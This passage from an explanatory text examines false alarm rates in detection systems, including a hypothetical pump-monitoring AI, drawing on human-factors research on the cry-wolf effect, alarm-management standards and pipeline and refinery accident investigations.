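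These figures assume that each reading goes wrong independently of the one before. In practice, a pump that vibrates harmlessly on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, and the crew will know about it by then. The daily AI therefore probably flags between 5 and 35 different sound pumps in a week.

The false alarm rate itself changes meaning with the schedule. Suppose a detector raises 10 false alarms a week across 1,000 sound pumps. That is a false alarm rate of 1% per pump-week, 0.14% per pump-day or 0.006% per pump-hour, and the crew gets the same 10 alarms. Anyone can make the rate look tiny by cutting time into smaller slices. To learn what the crew will face, the plant should ask how many false alarms it gets for each real failure:

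false alarms per real failure = false alarm rate × (odds against failure)

The odds have to use the same time intervals as the rate. For the weekly pump judgments, the result is 15 for the inspectors, 2.5 for the quiet AI and 20 for the sensitive AI.

Axelsson made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen users that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. If ten records count as one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 raises one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance,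 and that engineers should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect.

He then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. His figures for intrusions and log records are assumptions, as he says, and so is the choice of ten records as the unit. The conclusion would still hold if these changed by fairly large amounts, because 2 is so much smaller than 100,000.

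Collision warnings in cars are an even harder case, because the system judges the road continuously and most drivers go years without a crash. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed analytically that only a small proportion of warnings may be true, even when the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. At the pump plant, two alarms in a row from the quiet AI would raise the odds of failure from 1:499 to about 29:1, a predictive value of 97%, if the errors on the two readings were independent. But only 36% of failing pumps would set off both alarms,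 and a pump may seize while the crew waits for the second. If the errors aren't independent, the second alarm adds much less evidence.

### What crews find when they follow up

Some of the best field evidence comes from American railways, where more than 6,000 hot-box detectors, infrared sensors beside the track, measure the temperature of each wheel bearing on passing trains. *An investigation into wayside hot-box detector efficacy and optimization* (Tarawneh, Aranda and colleagues, 2019) reports a study by the bearing maker Amsted Rail covering 2001 to 2007. Inspectors found no defect in nearly 40% of the bearings that crews had removed after a detector flagged them. About 60% of the removed bearings had a confirmed fault, a far higher share than any at the pump plant.

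That figure is remarkable given how many checks the detectors make. They usually stand 15 to 30 miles apart, and a freight car has eight bearings, so a 100-car train on a 900-mile trip goes through about 24,000 to 48,000 bearing checks. Even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the train would stop for a sound bearing two to five times.

The railways get so few false alarms by setting the alarm threshold very high. One common criterion is a bearing more than 94°C hotter than the surrounding air, and a bearing that hot may be close to failing. Tarawneh and colleagues cite a bearing that failed within 96 seconds of passing a detector that had raised no alarm. From 2009 to 2018, the detectors missed 151 defective bearings in the United States and Canada, all of which caused derailments. Putting detectors closer together has had limited effect because overheated bearings fail so quickly. Some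 railways have started to follow each bearing's temperature from one detector to the next, to catch defects while the bearing is only warm.

The figure is much worse in military aviation. Maintainers of the F-35 fighter at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida told visiting members of a House subcommittee that 80% of the problems the aircraft's logistics software identified were false positives. That 80% is an estimate from conversations, not a count. In June 2015, the aviation news outlet AIN (2015) quoted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, as expecting "negligible" false reports once later software arrived.

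All such figures depend on what counts as confirmed. An inspector may find nothing wrong with a bearing that really was running hot, or may find a fault that might have done no harm for another year. Once the crew has replaced the part, nobody will know. A plant that opens only the flagged pumps soon learns what share of its alarms are true, but it learns about misses only when something breaks. The railways can count their 151 misses because each one derailed a train. To estimate the hit rate before something breaks, a plant has to open some unflagged pumps, and with failures at 1 in 500 it will have to open a lot of them.

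### People miss rare things too

So far we have assumed that the inspectors' hit rate stays at 80% however rare failures are, but real people's hit rate falls when the things they are looking for are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images, imitating airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

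Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed about 12%.

Part of this is sensible. By the likelihood-ratio rule, someone looking for a rarer target should require stronger evidence before reporting it, and will then miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. But the rule also weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, and a searcher who has seen only sound pumps for months may adjust to how rare faults are without accounting for the harm of missing one.

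If the plant measured its inspectors' 80% hit rate on a test set where half the pumps were failing, they may well catch fewer on their ordinary rounds. Suppose the true figure is 60% and their false alarms haven't fallen as well. Then they cost the plant 94,970 a week rather than 54,970, which is more than the quiet AI costs. An AI with a fixed threshold doesn't get used to healthy pumps in this way, though its hit rate can still change if the faults do. The plant can measure its inspectors' real hit rate as Evans and her colleagues did, by mixing recordings from pumps known to have failed into the ordinary week's work, a few at a time.

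## How people respond to alarms that are often false

The cost figures for the pump plant assume that the crew opens every pump the AI flags. At the sensitive setting, that means opening about 42 pumps in an average week and finding a fault in about two of them. A mechanic who has just opened twenty sound pumps may well leave the next one until tomorrow, or skip it. If that pump is failing, it will seize just as if the AI had missed it.

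The AI's benefit to the plant therefore depends on the **response rate**, the share of alarms that people act on. If the crew skips alarms at random, the share of failures it prevents is the hit rate (the share of failures the AI catches) times the response rate. If the AI catches 90% of failures and the crew acts on half of the alarms, the crew prevents only 45% of failures.

### Compliance and reliance

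In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alarm system. **Compliance** is acting when the alarm sounds, and **reliance** is staying passive while it is silent. According to Meyer, compliance depends mainly on what share of the alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence means that all is well.

At the pump plant, only 4.3% of the sensitive AI's alarms are true, but 99.98% of the pumps it passes are sound. A crew could sensibly doubt its alarms and still trust it when it passes a pump.

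The **cry-wolf effect** is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alarms after many false ones. The name comes from the fable, through a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Slower responses and fewer responses don't always occur together. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, volunteers mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the alarms were true, and much more slowly when only 25% were.

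People usually respond to alarms that are sometimes false in one of two ways. With **probability matching**, the share of alarms they act on is about the share they expect to be true, such as 30% if they expect 30% to be true. With **all-or-nothing responding**, they act on practically every alarm or practically none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had 138 students work on other tasks while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched, and about 10% responded all-or-nothing. More urgent alarms and a harder main task changed the response rates only modestly.

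When most alarms are false and people can't tell which ones are true, matching is less accurate than ignoring every alarm. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and somebody matches by acting on a random 30% of them. They will be right about 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while somebody who ignores every alarm will be right 70% of the time. But ignoring every alarm means missing every failure. If a miss does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, matching does less harm than ignoring every alarm, and acting on every alarm does less still.

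### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) is the most thorough test of these patterns. In its four experiments, a total of 256 students played control-room operators in a chemical plant. About six containers of finished product went past each minute, and an automatic check showed a green light for those that seemed good and a red light for those that seemed faulty. The student had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass, while also ordering chemicals, which involved doing sums.

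The automatic check had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% in every condition. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, from 5% for one group to 81% for another. By Bayes' rule, this raised the chance that a red light was correct from 0.1 to 0.9. Each student first practised on 100 containers with feedback, then saw a table of how often the check was right and wrong, so none of them had to guess how reliable the alarms were.

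In the opening experiment, the 56 students could not look inside the containers. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1 acted on about 16% of the alarms, while those whose alarms had a value of 0.7 or higher acted on nearly all. The response rate rose sharply between predictive values of 0.5 and 0.7.

Individual students responded in different ways, although the averages look like probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 acted on some and ignored others, and the remaining three acted on practically every alarm, including one student for whom nine in ten were false. Those who acted on some alarms generally acted on more of them than matching would predict, 20% when 10% were true and 66% when half were.

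Was it foolish to ignore so many? Under the rules of the experiment, it wasn't. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, and the points turned into money. If *V* is the share of alarms that are true, acting on an alarm earns, on average,

2*V* − 2(1 − *V*) = 4*V* − 2

and ignoring it earns 2 − 4*V*. Ignoring pays better whenever *V* is below 0.5. At 0.1, a student gained 1.6 points on average for every alarm ignored and lost 1.6 for every alarm acted on. Ignoring alarms also left more time for ordering chemicals, and the students with the least trustworthy alarms did order more. This is the threshold rule again, with a miss and a false alarm costing the same.

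Under the rule, operators at the pump plant should act on any alarm with more than a 0.5% chance of being true, because a miss there costs 200 times as much as a false alarm. The experiment shows that many people will ignore alarms when that is sensible, though nearly as many won't ignore them completely. It doesn't show that people will ignore alarms whatever the stakes. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their payoffs may have encouraged people to ignore alarms, since real misses are often much worse than false alarms and the real costs are rarely known in detail.

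In the next experiment, the only change was that the 80 students could call up a heat image that showed for certain whether a container was good. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. Even the students whose alarms were false nine times in ten kept checking almost all of them, although Manzey and colleagues had expected students to ignore alarms that were nearly always false and to check mostly when an alarm was about as likely to be true as false. No student ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and in the two groups with the least trustworthy alarms, only two students ignored more than half.

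Students also made better decisions when more of the alarms were false. They got 98% of their alarm decisions right at a predictive value of 0.1, compared with 87% at 0.9, where many simply accepted the red light. But checking took time. In the three groups where half or more of the alarms were false, students ordered about 61 batches of chemicals, compared with 75 in the experiment without a heat image.

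The two errors counted equally in the payoffs, but the students did not weigh them equally. They mostly accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but checked when there was a 10% risk of letting a bad one through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students, who were playing chemical plant operators, may have felt that a miss was worse, or that people forgive themselves more easily for a mistake made by following an aid than for one made by ignoring it.

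Making the check take 14 seconds instead of eight had little effect, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the last experiment, 60 students were given a third task, changing the coolant in a series of tanks. This extra work led the group at 0.1 to ignore most of its alarms, even though the heat image was available. At 0.3 and 0.5, the most common response was still to check.

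These results are reassuring for a plant whose crew has the data and time to check an alarm before deciding. But the heat image in the experiment was always right, whereas a pump's vibration record often isn't, and Manzey and colleagues do not establish how good the raw data must be to have this effect. Acting on an alarm in the experiment also took only a click or two, while opening a pump takes a mechanic, tools and part of a shift. Real response rates could therefore be lower.

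### The same pattern in other experiments

In the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an aid that sometimes made mistakes. A search of six databases had found more than 20,000 separate records, most of which didn't report experiments on people.

People followed alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms were true. The slope was 0.74, so a rise of 10 percentage points in this share, called the predictive value, went with a rise of about 7 points in unchecked compliance. The slope for reliance on silence was 0.89, which was not significantly different. People checked less as the aid improved. At a predictive value of about 70%, they went from mostly checking alarms first to mostly following them without checking. This threshold is rough because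 the checking figures for alarms come from only three publications.

In another experiment with 125 participants, Schuler found that people learned from the feedback on each trial. They adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately, and moved towards the strategy that would have earned them the most. Participants in other experiments who knew in advance how often the aid was right adjusted slightly faster.

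These findings are little evidence of how people respond to an alarm that is true 4% of the time. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of NASA-supported slides, calls the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high. Failures are also so common in the experiments that they have far more true alarms than the pump plant would.

### Whether false alarms hurt more than misses

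When an engineer lowers an alarm's threshold, it misses fewer problems but gives more false alarms, and people may work with it quite differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half the trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to report it.

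Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The others had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. For one group, it caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. For another, it raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

The aid that caught every failure but gave false alarms did more harm than the aid that missed four in five failures. Students who got false alarms took 1.91 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.88 for those whose aid missed failures and 0.82 for those with no aid. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. They reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, but they seem to have reread the gauge before each report. They also went along with a third of the false alarms.

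More surprisingly, the false alarms also reduced reliance. Silence always meant that nothing was wrong in this group, so the students could have focused fully on steering until an alarm sounded. Instead, they steered worse than students with no aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance. When the miss-prone aid did sound, students reacted as fast as those with the perfect aid.

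This result may not apply directly to machinery. The students could read the gauge themselves, so they could still catch a failure the AI missed. At a plant where nobody checks the pumps the AI marks as sound, an AI that often misses failures would do far more damage than it did in this experiment.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a task resembling flying while a traffic display warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. The warnings were 75% accurate in two experiments, with 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. When there were more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the warnings, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better.

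The two findings may differ because false alarms made up different shares of the alarms people heard. In the pilots' experiments, the shift towards false alarms lowered the share of true alarms only from 78% to 72%. In the joystick experiment, that share was 100% for the miss-prone aid and 56% for the aid prone to false alarms. Some false alarms seem to be worth accepting in exchange for fewer misses, but they do harm when they make up a large share of alarms. Responding later may also have helped the pilots, because the paths of two aircraft become clearer as they get closer.

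False alarms also harmed reliance, although in Meyer's account they should affect only compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, using a simulated collision warning for drones with 68 people and making the two errors equally noticeable. Trust fell by similar amounts with both. Compliance was lower with the aid prone to false alarms, and reliance was lower with the aid prone to misses, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

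If the result is lopsided because some errors are easier to notice than others, the same should happen at a pump plant, where the crew can't help noticing false alarms. At the sensitive setting, the crew would open about 2,000 pumps a year that had nothing wrong with them and see perhaps 10 breakdowns that the AI had missed.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people watched moving road scenes for hazards. Warnings of varying reliability made no significant difference to how well they spotted the hazards, even when the hazards were ambiguous. People may rely on their own view of the road instead of the warnings.

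### Air traffic controllers and other professionals

Students in a laboratory know that nobody will die if they ignore an alarm. The best-known study of professionals at work, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found no cry-wolf effect. The researchers examined flight-track data around 495 alerts that had warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

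Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But they found no evidence that these controllers left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. The controllers had often told one of the aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerting software needed no substantial change.

The controllers had a radar display and, like the students with the heat image, could see whether an alert made sense. This is one of several possible reasons for the gap between these controllers and the students. When the paths of a pair of aircraft were harder to picture, controllers waited for the alert more and complied with it less, which fits the idea that they relied mostly on their own view of the traffic.

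The air traffic alerts were also more reliable than those in most of the experiments that produced a strong cry-wolf effect, since more than half of them were true. Students whose alarms were true half the time also rarely ignored them when they had a heat image to check. The air traffic study therefore contradicts the laboratory results less than it first seems to. It doesn't show how the same controllers would have treated alerts that were 96% false.

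A controller who ignores a true alert may also lose two aircraft and end their own career, and no experiment can reproduce those stakes. But the study was observational, so other differences between the centres could have hidden an effect of false alerts. When a controller acts before an alert, there is also no record of how quickly the alert alone would have prompted a response.

Alerts were far less reliable in a stretch of upper airspace in West Africa. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers examine all 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded there between January and November 2023. Only two were true. In 229 cases, the software mistook one aircraft for two because the aircraft's radar position didn't match the position it broadcast.

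Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 7 said they usually suppressed these alerts because there were so many, while the other 19 said they looked at each one before acknowledging it. Nearly three-quarters said the false alerts added to their workload. No incident resulted during the period, but this is weak evidence of safety, since there were only two true alerts to miss and the controllers had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier. Diack and colleagues think these other alerts, and the controllers' habit of thinking ahead, may explain why there were no incidents.

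Other professions do show the cry-wolf effect. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites studies in which 85% to 99.4% of hospital alarms were invalid and staff responded measurably more slowly to real events. It also cites work on security analysts, who learn to ignore whole types of alert that harmless local activity explains. This is more selective than ignoring alarms at random. For instance, a pump crew might know that one pump always shakes when the pump next to it starts up, and lose nothing by ignoring its alarms at those times.

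In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners on realistic X-ray images of cabin bags, with software that put a red frame around possible explosives. Only 48 of the software's 80 alarms were correct. The screeners could check each alarm against the image, and they accepted correct alarms far more often than incorrect ones. On average, they found at least 90% of the bombs, while the software caught only 75%.

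However, when the software framed something harmless in a bag that held a knife, the frame drew attention away from the knife, and screeners missed more knives. Although screeners were good at distinguishing true alarms from false ones, Huegli and colleagues recommend telling them to send every bag with an alarm for a further search, without first deciding whether the alarm is right.

### The break-even response rate

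Back at the pump plant, the effect of ignored alarms is easy to price. With no alarms at all, the two failures a week cost 200,000. If the crew acts on every one of the sensitive AI's alarms, it prevents 1.8 failures, worth 180,000, and spends 19,960 on false alarms, which leaves a net saving of 160,040. If it skips alarms at random, it gets the same fraction of the saving as it acts on:

weekly cost = 200,000 − 160,040 × response rate

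If the crew acts on every alarm, the sensitive AI costs 39,960 a week, as in the earlier comparison. If the crew acts on half of them, it costs 119,980, more than twice the inspectors' 54,970. The sensitive AI is cheaper than the inspectors only if the crew acts on more than about 91% of its alarms (145,030 / 160,040). The students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1, higher than this crew's, acted on about 16% of them when they couldn't check. At that rate, the sensitive AI would cost about 174,000 a week.

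The comparison is a little unfair to the AI because it assumes that the crew acts on everything the inspectors flag. Only about one in twenty of the pumps they flag is failing, which is hardly better than the rate for the AI's alarms. If the crew skipped the inspectors' flags as often as the AI's alarms, the AI would be cheaper at every response rate. The AI is cheaper only if the crew acts on its alarms at least 91% as often as on the inspectors' flags. The crew may not do so, particularly if the inspectors open the pumps themselves.

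The same arithmetic applies to the choice of threshold. The quiet AI costs 82,495 if the crew acts on all its alarms, so it costs less than the sensitive AI if the crew acts on fewer than about 73% of the sensitive AI's alarms. But people may skip some of the quiet AI's alarms too, since four in five of them are false. Schuler's slope gives a rough estimate of the difference in response rates. The quiet AI's alarms are true 19.4% of the time and the sensitive AI's 4.3%, a difference of 15 points, so the response rate should be about 11 points higher for the quiet AI. The sensitive AI would then still be cheaper as long as people acted on more than about 31% of its alarms. The slope comes from experiments with much better alarms, and it counts only people who followed an alarm without checking, so this is only weak evidence that the cry-wolf effect has to be steep to overturn the case for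 a sensitive threshold.

A crew may skip alarms that are worth acting on because the plant gets the benefit while the mechanic does the work. Acting on one of the sensitive AI's alarms is worth about 3,800 to the plant on average, but the mechanic has to do the dirty work of opening a pump and finds nothing 22 times out of 23. By the threshold rule, opening the pump is worthwhile for the mechanic only if a breakdown feels more than about 22 times as bad as a wasted opening. A breakdown costs the plant 200 times as much as a wasted opening, but it may feel much less bad to the mechanic if it happens on someone else's shift. Ignoring alarms can then be as reasonable for the mechanic as it was for the students, and still be disastrous for the plant.

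So far, the crew has been skipping alarms at random. The air traffic controllers and airport screeners weren't, and that changes the cost a great deal. With separate response rates for true and false alarms, the formula becomes

weekly cost = 200,000 − 180,000 × (share of true alarms acted on) + 19,960 × (share of false alarms acted on)

| What the crew does | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Weekly cost |
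|---|---|---|---|
| Opens every flagged pump | 100% | 100% | 39,960 |
| Skips half the alarms at random | 50% | 50% | 119,980 |
| Skips half the false alarms and no true ones | 100% | 50% | 29,980 |
| Checks first and dismisses most alarms | 90% | 10% | 39,996 |

Two crews that each act on about half the alarms can therefore differ in cost by 90,000 a week. Their overall response rates don't show this difference. The plant has to know how each crew responded to the true alarms, which it can find out by checking, after each breakdown, whether the AI had flagged the pump and what the crew did.

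The crew in the last row of the table is good at sorting alarms, dismissing nine in ten of the false ones and only one in ten of the true ones. Yet it gains nothing by checking first, because the extra breakdowns cost as much as the 18,000 a week it saves on needless openings, even before counting the time spent checking. At these prices, checking first saves money only if the check almost never clears a failing pump.

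That is an argument for taking the decision away from the crew. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm when misses are much worse than false alarms and people have no other data. Airlines already do this with warnings of an imminent collision, which pilots are usually told to obey. The recommendation for airport bags is the same, even though the screeners could see the X-ray.

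An order to act on every alarm works only if people have time to carry it out. A pilot may hear a collision warning a few times in a career, while the pump crew would have 42 pumps to open every week. If the crew has time for only ten, someone will still choose which 32 to skip.

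## What control rooms show about alarm load

For decades, refineries, chemical works and pipelines have also had more alarms than people could handle. Their engineers responded with standards, numerical limits and a routine for removing alarms, and accident investigators have recorded what operators did when there were too many alarms or the alarms were too hard to believe.

### What deserves to be an alarm

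Three documents explain how plants should apply the rule that an alarm must call for a timely response. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose members run industrial plants, published its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. The guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms.

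The practical test of an alarm is what the operator would do on hearing it. Reminders and status messages fail, and so does an AI's forecast of a bearing failure, which should go to whoever plans the repairs.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

The usual maximum is 12 alarms an hour for one operator, as a long-run average. More than 10 in 10 minutes is an **alarm flood**, a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. By EEMUA's definition, the flood lasts until a ten-minute period brings fewer than five new ones. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, combines targets from the three documents with the levels it considers poor:

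| For one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Time spent in a flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | over 5% |
| Alarms left standing for a day or more | under 5 | more than 20 |

These limits come mostly from committees rather than experiments. VanCamp (2016), then a manager at the control-system maker Emerson and a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee, says in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the published targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies involved. He adds that research on operators is still needed to validate them. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and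 see the process recover. At 12 alarms an hour, the operator has only five minutes for each.

A plant can measure its own alarm rates exactly, but an average can hide large differences over time. In an example from VanCamp, alarms averaged 16.5 an hour over most of a month, somewhat above the limit. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that floods took up about 9% of the time and produced 57% of the alarms. The operator was well within the limit most of the time, but during floods an alarm arrived every 36 seconds on average.

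### Cutting the number of alarms

The standard remedy is called rationalisation. A team of operators and engineers first agrees on what an alarm is for, then works through the system:

1. They list every alarm that the control system can raise. On an existing plant, the database usually holds the list, but often nobody knows why a particular alarm is there.
2. For each one, they write down the likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has. If there is nothing to do, they remove the alarm or turn it into a log entry.
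3. They set a priority from the severity of the consequence and the time available. The usual aim is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. Priorities exist so that an operator with two alarms knows which to deal with first, and a "high" label on half of them is no help.
4. They stop repeats. An alarm set at 90°C will sound over and over if the temperature wavers between 89°C and 91°C. With a "deadband", the alarm clears only when the reading has dropped to, say, 87°C, and a short delay filters out brief spikes.
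5. They suppress alarms that merely repeat known news. When a pump stops unexpectedly, it may set off one alarm for the pump, another for low flow and a third for low pressure. The system can be made to show only the first.

Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

Working through thousands of alarms takes a lot of labour, so plants often start with the few that sound most often. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of all alarms. Fixing those ten could remove most of them, but would probably help less in a flood, when many different alarms go off at once. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants estimate the benefit in advance by replaying the past month or year of alarms as if the proposed changes had already been made. Its guidance includes no before-and-after results from real plants.

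A plant can lower its alarm count without becoming safer. VanCamp points out that suppressing an alarm that has been standing for days improves the statistics but doesn't fix the fault behind it.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Operators had been pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open.

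The regulator counted 275 alarms for the two operators to handle in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read alarms at that rate, let alone act on them. Any alarm that might have led the operators to the shut valve was mixed in with hundreds of others.

The alarm flood was one of several failings. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor instrument maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens with no overview of the process. The refinery also tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have helped the operators understand the plant, but the valve would still have been faulty.

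### Marshall, 2010

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has described three pipeline leaks in which controllers had evidence of a leak but kept pumping or restarted. The most expensive to clean up was near Marshall, Michigan, where a pipeline burst at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The Canadian company Enbridge ran the pipeline from a control room in Edmonton.

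According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the rupture caused at least 11 alarms to reach the operator within about five minutes, just enough to count as a flood. One was a severe leak alarm, which signals the largest leaks. The analyst responsible for the leak-detection software attributed it to "column separation", a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. The alarm then cleared by itself, as such alarms do once oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying.

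The next shift's operator knew about the planned restart but not about the alarms. He started the line at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared within eight minutes. A second analyst also blamed it on column separation. The staff pumped for about an hour, stopped, and tried again at 7:20 for another half hour. Of the 843,444 gallons spilled, 81% escaped during those two attempts. A supervisor had just approved a third attempt when a gas utility worker called to report oil on the ground, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

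Column separation was a reasonable first guess. The line had had three cases of it in the previous 12 months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. The article also quotes a pipeline expert, Richard Kuprewicz, as saying that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. Suppose that rough figure is right. The cleanup had cost $767 million by 2012. If a prompt shutdown saves a tenth of such a sum, the threshold rule favors shutting down whenever a needless shutdown costs less than about $775,000 ($76.7 million / 99). Restarting could therefore be a mistake even when the alarm is probably false.

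The emergency services made a similar mistake. Firefighters answered a call about a smell that evening, tested the air for gas, found none and left. When more residents called, dispatchers told them that crews had already looked into it.

The pipe burst at a crack-like defect more than four feet long, which an inspection had found in 2005, so the alarms did not cause the rupture. Enbridge applied a smaller safety margin to cracks than to corrosion and never dug up that stretch. The NTSB also faulted Enbridge's control-room training and spill-response plan, as well as weak federal rules and oversight.

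### San Pedro Bay, 2021

NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) describes how controllers on an oil platform off Huntington Beach, California, restarted a leaking undersea pipeline seven times in 2021. Company procedure required them to shut down and isolate the pipeline whenever the system indicated a leak. After the first leak alarm, at 4:10 p.m. on 1 October, they let the pump run for another hour, stopped it, and restarted it half an hour later. Each restart brought another alarm, for a total of eight by 5:28 the next morning.

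The crew tried to explain those alarms by rebooting the leak-detection system, switching flow meters and comparing by hand how much oil went in and came out. The comparison showed 16 to 20 barrels an hour going missing. They then sent a boat to look for oil in the dark and restarted the pump when the boat's crew found none. A boat found the slick after sunrise. By then about 588 barrels had leaked, compared with about 34 in the first five minutes after the first alarm. The spill caused an estimated $160 million in damage.

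The NTSB gave several reasons why the controllers thought the alarms were false. A faulty tank had just let up to 100 times the normal amount of water into the pipeline, and the controllers blamed the water for odd readings. The software placed the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform itself, but it was miles away under the sea. When someone checked the platform and saw no oil, the crew became surer that the alarm was false.

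Controllers also received communication-loss alarms, which sounded whenever the platform lost contact with the shore for ten seconds or more. The company had upgraded the link in 2020 to reduce them, but controllers still received six in one two-hour period that day. The day controller took the first leak alarm for another of these because, he said, "it happens to us all the time". The communication-loss alarms weren't false, since contact had dropped out. But he had learned from them that a noise from that system usually meant an equipment fault, and he applied that lesson to the leak alarm. The investigators found no correlation between the two kinds of alarm.

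The doubt spread from one alarm to another, so this isn't quite the cry-wolf effect seen in the laboratory. It also happened when the communication-loss and leak alarms together came to only a few an hour, far below 12. Operators could disbelieve a true alarm even at a console that meets every benchmark in the table.

Again, the investigators named other causes. Two container ships had dragged their anchors across the pipeline in a storm the previous January because the anchorage was too close. Nobody told the pipeline company, and the damaged steel cracked slowly over nearly nine months. The controllers had no formal training on the leak-detection system and hadn't practised for a leak on a simulator. The day controller had slept about two hours before his shift, but the NTSB blamed the wrong response on poor training rather than fatigue.

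### A leak that set off no alarm

Removing alarms can also go too far. In November 2023, a pipeline in the Gulf of Mexico leaked about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil. According to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the control system's data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours, but the system did not alert the controller, who wasn't sure the data were right.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) that a pipeline controller noticed pressure changes within an hour of starting his 6 p.m. shift. The gauges showed less oil leaving the pipe than entering it, and by about 12:30 a.m. none was coming out. The company didn't shut the line down for nearly 13 hours.

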